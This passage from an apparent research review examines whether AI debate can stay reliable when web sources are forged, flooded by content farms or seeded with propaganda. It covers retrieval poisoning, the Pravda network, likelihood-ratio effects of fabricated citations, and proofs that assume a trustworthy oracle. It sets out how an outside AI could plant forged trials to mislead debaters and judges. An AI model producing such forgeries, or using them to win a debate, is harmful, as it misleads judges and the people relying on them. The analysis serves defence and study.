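A stronger model compared every document with the known answer. It rated as correct 51.7% of the original pages, 66.8% of the content-farm articles and 38.4% of the adversarial ones. The content-farm articles may have scored higher than the originals because an article that draws on several pages is more likely to include the answer.

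In each of 20 rounds, the researchers added one AI-written article to each question's original ten pages, so by the end 20 of the 30 documents (67%) were AI-written. Each time, a ranking method then chose the top ten documents, and a model wrote an answer from them. One ranking method was BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how well its words match the question, and the other was a language model that judged relevance. The results below are for the content-farm pool.

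| AI share of all documents | AI share of top ten (keyword ranking) | Correct answers (keyword ranking) | AI share of top ten (model ranking) | Correct answers (model ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 69% | 45% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 69% | 76% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 68% | 80% | 70% |

Both ranking methods favoured AI-written articles, which made up a larger share of the top ten results than of the pool. This effect was strongest when half of the pool was AI-written. The accuracy of the answers barely changed, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong.

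By the last round, about eight of the top ten results were articles that reworked the same ten original pages. If one original page contained a mistake, several of the eight might repeat it. A debater could then quote the mistake from four different websites, and software would verify all four quotes. A single origin can therefore dominate the evidence even when nobody intends to deceive and most answers are still correct.

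The adversarial articles did much worse in the rankings. When they were 67% of the pool, they made up 19% of the top ten under keyword ranking (down from 24% at the halfway point) and less than 0.1% under model ranking. Even when they reached the top ten, the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them.

Yu and colleagues conclude that harmful documents still reduced accuracy under keyword ranking, from 68.2% to 65.6%. That drop may be mostly noise, because accuracy under model ranking varied by a similar amount, between 66.6% and 69.0%, even though almost no adversarial articles reached the top ten.

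The experiment also doesn't show that a ranking model can recognise false statements. The adversarial articles differed from the content-farm ones in how closely they followed the original pages, as well as in accuracy, so the ranking model may have rejected them because they were less relevant. A determined outsider would try to supply false articles that matched the question as well as the content-farm articles did, and the experiment included none. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated generic content and not expert manipulation.

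### When a model finds its own articles

Druck and Smith studied a feedback loop that could form without any outsider wanting to influence anything. Someone asks a chatbot a question and publishes the answer as an article. The chatbot later finds the article while searching and uses it as a source. In one version of their simulation:

1. A model reads between five and ten web pages and answers a question ten times.
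2. The model expands one of those answers into an online article.
3. The article replaces one of the original pages.
4. The process repeats with the new set of pages, for up to 20 rounds.

One question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live video site). The ten answers named different mixes of streamers at first, but after five rounds they all named the same ones. One streamer who had appeared in half of the original answers was now in all ten, and another who had appeared often was gone.

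Druck and Smith call this collapse. A question that asks for a list has collapsed when all ten answers name the same things, and any other question has collapsed when all the answers they compared are paraphrases of one another. Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse. Some questions had uniform answers from the start, so the more informative result is the rise in the share of collapsed questions from 7% to 74% in their largest experiment. In that experiment, the new articles had to compete with the old pages in a search rather than automatically replacing them.

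A single article was sometimes enough. In one set of 101 list questions, 3% had collapsed before any replacement and 23% had after one.

The effect came from articles based on the models' own answers, not from AI-written text in general. Of the pages they were given, the models cited 38.9% of these articles, 9.4% of the AI-written pages that were already on the web and 7.4% of the human-written pages. The articles were often more direct and better organised, so Druck and Smith repeated the comparison using only pages with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness. The models still cited the articles almost three times as often (38.2% against 13.3%). Druck and Smith can't tell whether this was because of the articles' style or because their conclusions matched the models' own.

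These simulations probably overstate how quickly collapse would happen in practice, because nobody else published anything new during them. They also left out factual questions, such as whether caffeine improves learning, which should have a single answer. On such questions, a model could settle on a wrong answer and keep finding confirmation of it, though Druck and Smith did not test this. If it does happen, debate may offer limited protection, because the two debaters are often copies of the same model and would tend to favour the same article.

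### The Pravda network

The best-studied case of deliberate flooding is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Sadeghi led research on the network at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and cites an early 2025 count of 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year.

Much of this material is copied, so the network can publish in bulk without using AI to invent anything. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR studied the network's German edition, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years, and found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. She concluded that the articles were written mainly for chatbots rather than people, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

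In March 2025, Sadeghi and a colleague reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. They called the network's strategy "LLM grooming", which means publishing material so that language models will absorb or retrieve it.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that account. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries and in several sessions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site. Those 34 came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda for lack of better sources, and they call such a gap in reliable information a data void. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions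 designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers that had actually flagged a claim as disinformation.

The low rates are good evidence that the network had not corrupted chatbots' answers in general, but weaker evidence against targeting. The researchers argue that successful grooming would make Pravda citations appear across many kinds of question. But a deliberate campaign that worked only where nobody else had written anything would produce the same pattern they found, and they accept that somebody can create a data void on purpose.

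Other researchers have looked for signs of intent in how the network operates. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming", wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, calls the intent almost certain. DFRLab found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Developers use Common Crawl to train models, so a debater might learn false claims in training, before it searches for anything.

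However, a model doesn't necessarily learn the material in the archive. DFRLab gave a Meta model the opening sentence of an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing in the same test on another Russian site, which had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. DFRLab could not test most Pravda articles because the model was too old to have learned from them.

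### What happens on topics nobody else covers

Three tests from 2026 give very different rates of success for state propaganda, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference.

In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search engines failed more often, and sometimes the only relevant results on their first page repeated the claim. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed most often. NewsGuard had already checked all of the claims, and some concerned major events. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot corrected the error.

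The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, writes in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that another 31% used the claims without naming the source, and only 52% refuted them. One model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, using the outlet as its source.

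*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions chosen from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning, so the 70% is not directly comparable with the other tests' results. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of all its answers, and Claude did so in about a fifth.

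One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It hadn't, so no mainstream outlet had reported on it. Across eight identical prompts, Mistral's answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and noted that it had found no independent confirmation.

This case also makes the dispute over targeting less important for debate than it first appears. Anyone who invents an event, such as a caffeine trial, creates a new data void around it. An honest debater then faces the same shortage of contrary evidence whether the publisher was aiming at chatbots, human readers or nobody in particular.

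Blocking known propaganda sites may not solve the problem either. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites turned up in the search for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, although 34 answers are too few to rule out a real effect. One possible explanation is that other sites had already repeated the claims.

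Publishing accurate information on neglected topics may help more. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack and colleagues found that AI tools made more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that models did much better on such questions when fact-checking articles entered their training data. But someone has to notice a false claim before they can fact-check it.

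### Unsupported claims and invented references

AI also produces unsupported claims and fake citations. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the listed sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Models can also cite papers that don't exist. The quotation software from the debate experiments would catch such a citation because there would be no document to search, unless someone had also written the fake paper and put it online.

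## How much a citation is worth in a debate when sources can be fabricated

When Bob cites a caffeine trial from the web, the judge can't tell whether the trial is real or invented. She can still compare how likely she would be to see such a citation if Bob's claim were true and if it were false. If the two probabilities are equal, the citation should not change her mind, even if the trial is real.

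### What one citation is worth

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(citation | claim true) ÷ P(citation | claim false).

The judge multiplies her odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Bob claims that caffeine does not improve exam results. Suppose a genuine trial supporting him would turn up with probability 0.8 if he is right and 0.2 if he is wrong, since even a sound trial can get the wrong answer by chance. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so a judge who started at even odds should give Bob's claim a probability of 80% after seeing such a trial.

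Now suppose that an outside AI may have published a forged trial on Bob's side. Let f be the probability that such a forgery is available, and assume for the moment that f is the same whether or not Bob is right. The judge can't distinguish forged trials from genuine ones, so she sees a supporting trial if there is a forged one, or if there isn't but there is a genuine one:

LR = [f + (1 − f) × 0.8] ÷ [f + (1 − f) × 0.2].

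| f | Chance of a supporting trial if Bob is right | Chance if Bob is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Judge's belief after seeing it | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 52% | 53% |

The last column is for a judge who accepts the claim if she sees a supporting trial and rejects it otherwise. At f = 0.9, she does little better than tossing a coin. The genuine trials are as reliable as before, but Bob could nearly always cite a supporting trial even if the claim were false.

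Forgery doesn't change how strongly a missing citation counts against Bob. The chance that he has nothing to cite is 0.2(1 − f) if he is right and 0.8(1 − f) if he is wrong, so the ratio is always a quarter. But forgery makes missing citations rarer, so the judge can seldom use this evidence. If Bob is wrong, he has nothing to cite 80% of the time when nobody forges anything, but only 8% of the time at f = 0.9.

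In practice, f probably depends on whether the claim is true, because a company whose claim already has good evidence has less reason to forge any. If forgers act only when the claim is false, the ratio becomes 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8f), which falls to 1 when f is 0.75. When f is higher than that, a supporting citation is evidence against the claim.

All these probabilities are invented, and a real judge has no good way to estimate f. The share of AI-written pages in search results is not a good estimate of f, because most of those pages are not forgeries and forgers concentrate on the questions they care about.

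### Choosing from many studies

A citation can lose its value even when no source is forged. Suppose Bob can cite any one of 20 independent trials, each with the same probabilities as before. If he is wrong, the chance that at least one trial supports him is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. If he is right, it is practically 100%. The ratio of these two chances is only 1.01, so the judge learns almost nothing from Bob's citation.

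Debate has a good remedy for this because Alice can point to the trials that contradict Bob. If he is wrong, about 16 of the 20 will. Each supporting trial multiplies the odds that Bob is right by 4 and each contrary trial divides them by 4, so 4 supporting trials and 16 contrary ones leave odds of about 17 million to one against him.

Alice's remedy works only if nobody adds to the collection. Twelve forged trials would bring the count to 16 on each side, and a judge who accepted them all would be back at even odds.

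### Copies of one source

Five independent trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 4⁵ = 1,024, which takes a judge from even odds to 99.9% confidence. Five copies of one trial have a combined ratio of only 4, which should take her to 80%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calls a report that adds apparent support without adding information an "epistemic Sybil", after the Sybil attack, in which one computer user poses as many. Such a report may have a new name, new wording or even a new argument. Similar wording doesn't prove copying, because researchers who work independently sometimes produce nearly identical reports.

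Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. According to a formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier work, k sources whose errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ are worth

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

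Some language models give copied reports far too much weight. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The models knew nothing about these people, so the reports were almost all they had to go on. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
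|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost anything after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks the most sensible of the four, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. It did take the note into account, and its rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. Rewording a report takes an outside AI almost no effort. None of these models is recent, and stronger ones may do better.

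One fix is to remove the copies before the judge sees them. A program that compared wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that language models had reworded. A second method, which checked whether a later report mentioned any new people, places or organisations, caught most of the reworded copies. Metales and colleagues don't solve the case where several outlets coordinate on a false claim without copying one another. An outside AI could create such a case by writing up five invented trials, each with its own methods and numbers.

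Another remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this with puzzles that had a hidden yes-or-no answer. Two sources each gave three reports, and any single report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how closely reports from the same source depended on one another, so the model's answer could be compared with the exact correct probability.

When the three reports were pure copies, counting each source once was right, and the instruction to do so helped Claude Haiku 5.5. When the reports erred independently, following it meant discarding good evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it perfectly in that condition, which typically left their answers about 21 percentage points from the correct probability, though they were almost exactly right without it. A judge therefore needs to know how sources are related, and real search results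 don't include that information.

### Whether the opponent can expose a forgery

In debate, the opponent has a reason to attack bad evidence. How much this helps against a forgery depends on what the debaters know.

Suppose Bob cites a forged trial, and Alice knows it is forged because the report names a university department that doesn't exist. She gains by exposing it, as Irving and colleagues intended. But her accusation alone is weak evidence, because she would also gain by calling a genuine trial a forgery. If she would accuse 95% of forged trials and 90% of genuine ones, her accusation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. She needs something the judge can check, such as the university's own list of departments.

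If Bob is the one who knows the source is forged, he has a reason to keep quiet, though the risk of exposure may still deter him from citing it. Suppose that citing the forgery raises his chance of winning from 30% to 70% if nobody notices, but he loses if Alice exposes it. Then citing it improves his overall chance of winning as long as the chance of exposure is below 57%. A developer can weaken this incentive by penalising exposed forgeries more heavily, because Bob is a player in the game and training changes his behaviour.

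**Neither debater knows.** Here Bob cites the trial in good faith. Alice searches for a flaw but finds nothing that contradicts it, as with other invented events. She may spend her turns on weaker objections or concede the point. The judge ends up with a false belief even though both debaters are honest and trying to win.

No change to the scoring can deter the outside AI that wrote the report, because it isn't a player in the debate. Training may even make matters worse. If judges keep accepting a certain kind of forged page, debaters who find such pages will win more often, and training will reinforce looking for them.

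If both debaters are copies of one model, the second also adds less scrutiny than one might expect. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an outside source's error more readily when the error matches an answer they already found plausible. Two copies of a model find the same answers plausible, so a forgery that fools one will often fool the other.

**Both debaters use the forgery.** Suppose the invented trial reports no benefit from caffeine overall but a large benefit for students who slept badly. Bob quotes the first result and Alice quotes the second. Neither questions whether the trial took place, and the judge treats its existence as agreed.

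Perfect players shouldn't leave a fabricated document unchallenged. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so if the document helps Alice, Bob would gain by discrediting it. But real debaters can misjudge whom a document helps, and both may think it helps them. An attack also uses up limited space and may fail. And if Alice has taken her own evidence from similar websites, attacking Bob's source may make the judge doubt hers as well.

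### Would a stronger debater notice?

More capable debaters should catch more forgeries. They could recompute a trial's statistics, look for impossible dates and compare the report with everything else its supposed researchers have published. These checks would probably expose a careless forgery. The debaters may also be more capable than the forger, because developers' best models are often ahead of what outsiders can use.

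In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that greater capability did not protect models from fabricated evidence. They used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into false claims and then write evidence for them. One copy drafted the evidence, a second looked for conflicts with known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove them. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

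GPT-5 is newer and more capable than the model that wrote the evidence. When it saw no evidence, it rated its belief in the subtlest false claims at 1.9 on average. Evidence that had gone through three rounds of rewriting raised that average to 3.9. Evidence from an older method had no such effect, so the rewriting made the difference. Across all the models, belief in false claims rose by an average of 93%.

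This test shows that a model that easily recognises a falsehood stated without evidence may accept it once a weaker model has written good evidence for it. It doesn't show that the forgeries would have survived a debate, because no opponent argued against them.

If a forger's reports have the same features as genuine ones, at the same rates, no reader can use the text alone to tell them apart. Exposing a forgery then requires access to outside records as well as intelligence.

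A forger can also make up for good detection by publishing more forgeries. Suppose Alice exposes 90% of them. If one forged trial is certain to exist, it survives 10% of the time, and a supporting citation is still worth a ratio of about 2.9. If there are ten forged trials, and Alice's chances of catching them are independent, at least one survives 65% of the time and the ratio drops to 1.3. Her chances would be better if catching one forgery led her to the others, for example because they all came from the same website.

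### When true evidence looks fake

A judge can also be too suspicious. If nobody has forged anything but the judge assumes that f is 0.9, she will treat a genuine trial as worth 1.07 when it is worth 4. She moves from 50% to 52% when she should move to 80%. A dishonest debater can exploit this without forging anything, by reminding her how many fakes there are.

With Khan and colleagues' first instructions, a model judge gave quotes that had failed the software check as much weight as quotes that had passed. They rewrote the instructions to stress the difference, and the judge began to discount unverified quotes. Its accuracy rose when the debater with the wrong answer had used such quotes, but fell when the debater with the right answer had used them, because a true argument with a badly copied quote now counted for less.

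The same trade-off appears in the experiment with invented people. The models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates in every condition because they had no way to tell them apart. So the note that stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting false claims also stopped it from accepting true ones. In a later test with real news articles, removing copies reduced the share of false claims that Llama accepted from around 60% to less than 10%, but also lowered the share of true claims it accepted by 10 percentage points. For phi4, the share of true claims accepted fell by only 2.4 points, so filtering out copies can be worthwhile.

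*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which tests debate on mathematics problems, gives the judge a stricter rule. If a solution relies on an advanced published result without proving it, the judge must mark the solution wrong, since the debater may have made the result up. This is reasonable in mathematics, where an honest debater can supply the proof. But nobody can prove within a debate that a caffeine trial took place, so the same rule would exclude real trials as well as fabricated ones.

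Instructions to be critical can also lead a judge to invent objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a judge that had to look for its own counterexample to a piece of code. It rejected the code even though the code passed all ten tests and both debaters had described it correctly. The judge objected to a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. This is a single case, but it suggests that a judge told to expect forgeries might mistake genuine reports for them.

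### What judges do with sources they can't check

In the experiments with hidden stories, debaters quoted from a text that defined the right answer. Two studies have since tested debates about the real world.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources the experimenters gave them. Other sessions used consultancy instead of debate.

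| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate raised accuracy in both groups by about seven percentage points. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Most worryingly, in the 140 consultancies where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% of judgements were still right at the end, even though the consultants used no forged sources.

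Debate reduced this damage. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies. That protection came from an opponent who disputed the evidence, so if neither debater suspects that a trial is forged, the judge is no better off on that point than in a consultancy.

Carro and colleagues ran debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker model judges gained little and some got worse. Gemma 3 is a small open model, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. When the experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after.

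Human judges' accuracy rose from 46% to 65% when they voted in groups after the debate, with more weight given to confident members. Larger panels of models did no better than smaller ones. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three, as one would expect if copies of a judge, like copies of a source, add little information. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels that mixed five models, but it did not help panels of copies.

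People and models also respond to things unrelated to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. The debaters were told not to make up facts. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, padding or fallacious reasoning. This moved judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The experimenters had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one model judge, so the effect might be smaller without that selection.

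Models give weight to a source's name even when they have no other information about the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts from invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. A forger could presumably get the same advantage by inventing an official-sounding agency. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

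Asking a model to judge how trustworthy its sources are may not help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which a model rated the trustworthiness of its documents before revising its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its score went from 85.03 to 85.19.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had two AI debaters argue before a less informed judge after someone else planted forged sources for them to find, though several come close.

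- In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini on questions of opinion. When it could invent statistics and also tailor its arguments to the person, it changed their views 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a written argument by a human. The person was both opponent and judge, and the fabrications came from the debater itself.
- *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) has one model defend a true answer from TruthfulQA and another a false one before a model judge. Each speaks once, and there are no planted sources.
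- At Touché, a 2025 competition for debating systems, each system retrieved arguments from a collection that the organisers supplied and was scored on its replies. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, describe six entries whose instructions told them not to include specific citations, so nobody could challenge a source.
- Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, let debaters search the live web. They also use web search to score whether the debaters' facts are true, and train on the scores. A forgery that ranked well could mislead the debater and the scorer together.

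Miyaguchi and Johnston also found that models from the same family gave similar scores when judging the replies, but that this agreement predicted the official ratings poorly. In one debate, a system argued for its opponent's side. All six model judges passed the reply on all four criteria, although human annotators had failed it on all four.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. They made false documents by replacing the correct answer in a real web page with a plausible wrong one, and mixed these with accurate and irrelevant pages. A separate copy of a model read each document and answered the question from that document alone. The copies then read a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own, while another model combined the results.

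This discussion improved accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points on an existing test of resistance to misinformation. A large gap remained on the new documents, and it grew when false documents outnumbered those supporting a correct answer. However, no agent was trying to win, and the model that combined the answers was not a less informed judge. The false documents were also made by simple substitution and were not designed to survive an opponent's scrutiny.

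The missing experiment would need a sealed copy of part of the web, so that the forgeries could never reach real readers, and questions whose answers the experimenters know. A third model, which takes no part in the debate, would write the forgeries and try to make judges accept the wrong answer. The experimenters would then vary four things:

- **What the debaters know.** In some debates neither would know which documents are forgeries. In others, the experimenters would tell one debater or both.
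- **How many forgeries there are, and how they are related.** Five copies of one invented trial should have a different effect from five separately written ones.
- **What the judge has heard.** Some judges would get a warning about forgeries when there are none, to measure how often they reject genuine evidence.
- **The method.** Debate should face consultancy and a judge who reads the search results alone.

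If the likelihood-ratio analysis is right, debate should keep most of its advantage when one debater knows about a forgery and can prove it, and lose most of it when neither knows. An experiment to test this would need about 290 judgements in each condition to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% by the usual statistical standards. That is nearly twice as many debates as Michael and colleagues ran with human debaters, but with AI debaters the main constraint would be the judges' time.

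## What the proofs and safety arguments for debate assume about outside information

Without that experiment, the strongest case for debate is mathematical. Theorists have proved that, under stated conditions, the debater with the right answer can win without requiring more work than the judge can do. Some of these theorems cover debates that depend on search results, but they define the right answer as whichever one follows from those results. A forged page can therefore change which debater can win.

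### The oracle model

In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one to represent human judgement and any other input from outside the debate, such as search results or sensor readings. They treat a task as a plan, written in ordinary language, that can query the oracle at any step.

Suppose the traveller in the holiday debate leaves for Bali in four weeks and needs a passport. The plan is to look up how long an expedited passport takes, compare that with four weeks, and answer yes if there is time. Bob claims that the answer is yes, and Alice disputes it. In the simplest protocol:

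1. Bob writes out every step of the plan, including the answer he expects the oracle to give to each query.
2. Alice points to one step that she thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, with at most one query to the oracle.

If Bob has every step right, any step Alice picks will pass. If his final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Alice can find it by running the plan herself. So the judge needs only one query, even if the plan has a million steps. The honest debater needs computing time of order T log T for a plan of T steps, little more than it takes to run the plan, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

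The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training, rather than consulting it. The judge actually queries the oracle, and the answer comes from a person or, in the passport example, a search engine.

### The theorem for uncertain answers

Human raters disagree with one another, so the main theorem allows the oracle to answer at random. Each query gets a yes with some fixed probability, independently each time. Let M be the plan, O the oracle and x the question, and write M^O(x) = 1 when the plan answers yes using that oracle. The theorem has three parts:

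- **Completeness.** If P[M^O(x) = 1] > 2/3, then Bob, who claims yes, can follow the protocol and win with probability at least 3/5, whatever Alice does.
- **Soundness.** If P[M^O(x) = 1] < 1/3, then Alice can follow the protocol and keep Bob's chance of winning to at most 2/5, whatever he does.
- **Cost.** The judge makes a number of queries of order K², where K measures how sensitive the plan is to changes in the oracle's answers. This number does not grow with the length of the plan.

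The gap between 3/5 and 2/5 is enough, because the judge can repeat the debate and go with the majority of the results.

As in the caffeine review, Bob states a probability for each uncertain step. The judge tests that probability only if Alice objects, by sending that step's query to the oracle many times. Each debater also supplies a random number at every uncertain step, and the sum of the two numbers determines which answer the plan continues with, so neither debater can control the outcome alone.

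Under the published protocol with K = 2, the judge rules against Bob if his figure is off by 1/1200 or more, and needs about 80 million samples to settle one objection. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so the exact number matters little. The theorem is about how the work required grows, and it doesn't show that a panel of human raters could run the protocol.

### When the oracle's answers are false

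The theorem holds for any oracle, including one that gives false answers. Suppose the true waiting time for a passport is ten weeks, but forged pages make every search return two weeks. The plan's answer is then yes, and Bob is the honest debater in the theorem's sense because he correctly reports what the plan gives with this oracle. Alice knows the real waiting time, so she objects to the lookup. The judge repeats the search, gets two weeks and rules for Bob.

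The protocol therefore enforces the false answer as reliably as it would the true one. Training makes this worse because debaters win by predicting what the judge's query will return. Alice would learn to predict two weeks and stop objecting.

After training, the two models still run the protocol, but without human feedback. The developer trusts Bob's output unless Alice points out a flaw. If a forged page first appears at this stage, only Alice can challenge it.

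Later work on the model does not cover Alice's position either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle to represent what the debaters know and people don't, but assumes that this oracle agrees with the human oracle whenever the human oracle gives an answer. In this model, a debater can therefore know things that the judge's sources don't settle, but can't know that those sources are wrong.

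A defender of the theorem could reply that the passport plan was careless, and that a better plan would check the source, for example by confirming that the website belongs to the passport office or by telephoning the office. The theorem would then guarantee that the debaters carried out these checks properly, with no extra work for the judge beyond any increase in K. But each check also ends in a query to the oracle, so the better plan helps only if it includes at least one anchor, meaning a check whose result an outside party cannot change by publishing more text.

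### How much error the theorem tolerates

The sensitivity K has an exact definition. A plan M is K-Lipschitz at oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every question x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × (the largest value of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]| over all queries z).

In words, if no answer's probability shifts by more than some amount, the plan's output shifts by less than K times that amount.

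A plan that looks up three different yes-or-no facts and goes with the majority has K = 2. If each answer's probability shifts by at most 0.05, the output shifts by less than 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Suppose the first lookup always returns yes, the second always returns no and the third is a coin toss. The plan then answers yes half the time. The first lookup can't shift any further towards yes, but if the other two each shift by 0.05, the second returns yes 5% of the time and the third 55%. The plan then answers yes about 57% of the time, a shift of 0.07, which is within the bound.

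A developer can allow for shifts of this size. The theorem requires a plan to give the right answer more than two thirds of the time. A plan that is right at least 77% of the time with accurate inputs will still meet that requirement after a shift of less than 0.10. This margin is useful protection when all the raters on a panel are slightly biased.

A forged page, by contrast, changes the answer to one query from a certain no to a certain yes, so the largest shift is 1. The bound then limits the shift in the plan's output to less than 2 × 1 = 2, which doesn't help the judge because probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

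The output doesn't have to change, though. If all three lookups truly return no, one forged yes leaves the majority at no. But if one truly returns yes, forging a second yes turns a certain no into a certain yes. The Lipschitz bound is the same in both cases because it depends only on the size of the largest shift, not on how many answers shift or which ones.

Choosing plans with a smaller K won't solve the problem. The bound is informative about a complete forgery only if K is below 1. But a plan that satisfies the theorem's conditions with a K of 1/6 or less would give the same majority answer with every possible oracle. Such a plan is safe from forged evidence only because evidence of any kind barely affects it. At the other extreme, a plan that needs twenty separate lookups all to return yes has K = 20, so the judge must do a hundred times as much work as at K = 2.

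Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, and ask whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some queries wrongly. They suggest two versions of the problem. In the first, the errors can fall on any small set of queries. In the second, the wrong answers can be anything, but they fall on a random set of queries. The second version doesn't describe forgery, because forgers choose their targets. The first is closer, but someone would still have to show that an outside AI could corrupt only a small number of answers.

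### Why the proofs have to work for every oracle

Because theorists can't write human judgement down as a formula, they prove theorems about debate that hold even when the oracle's answers are false.

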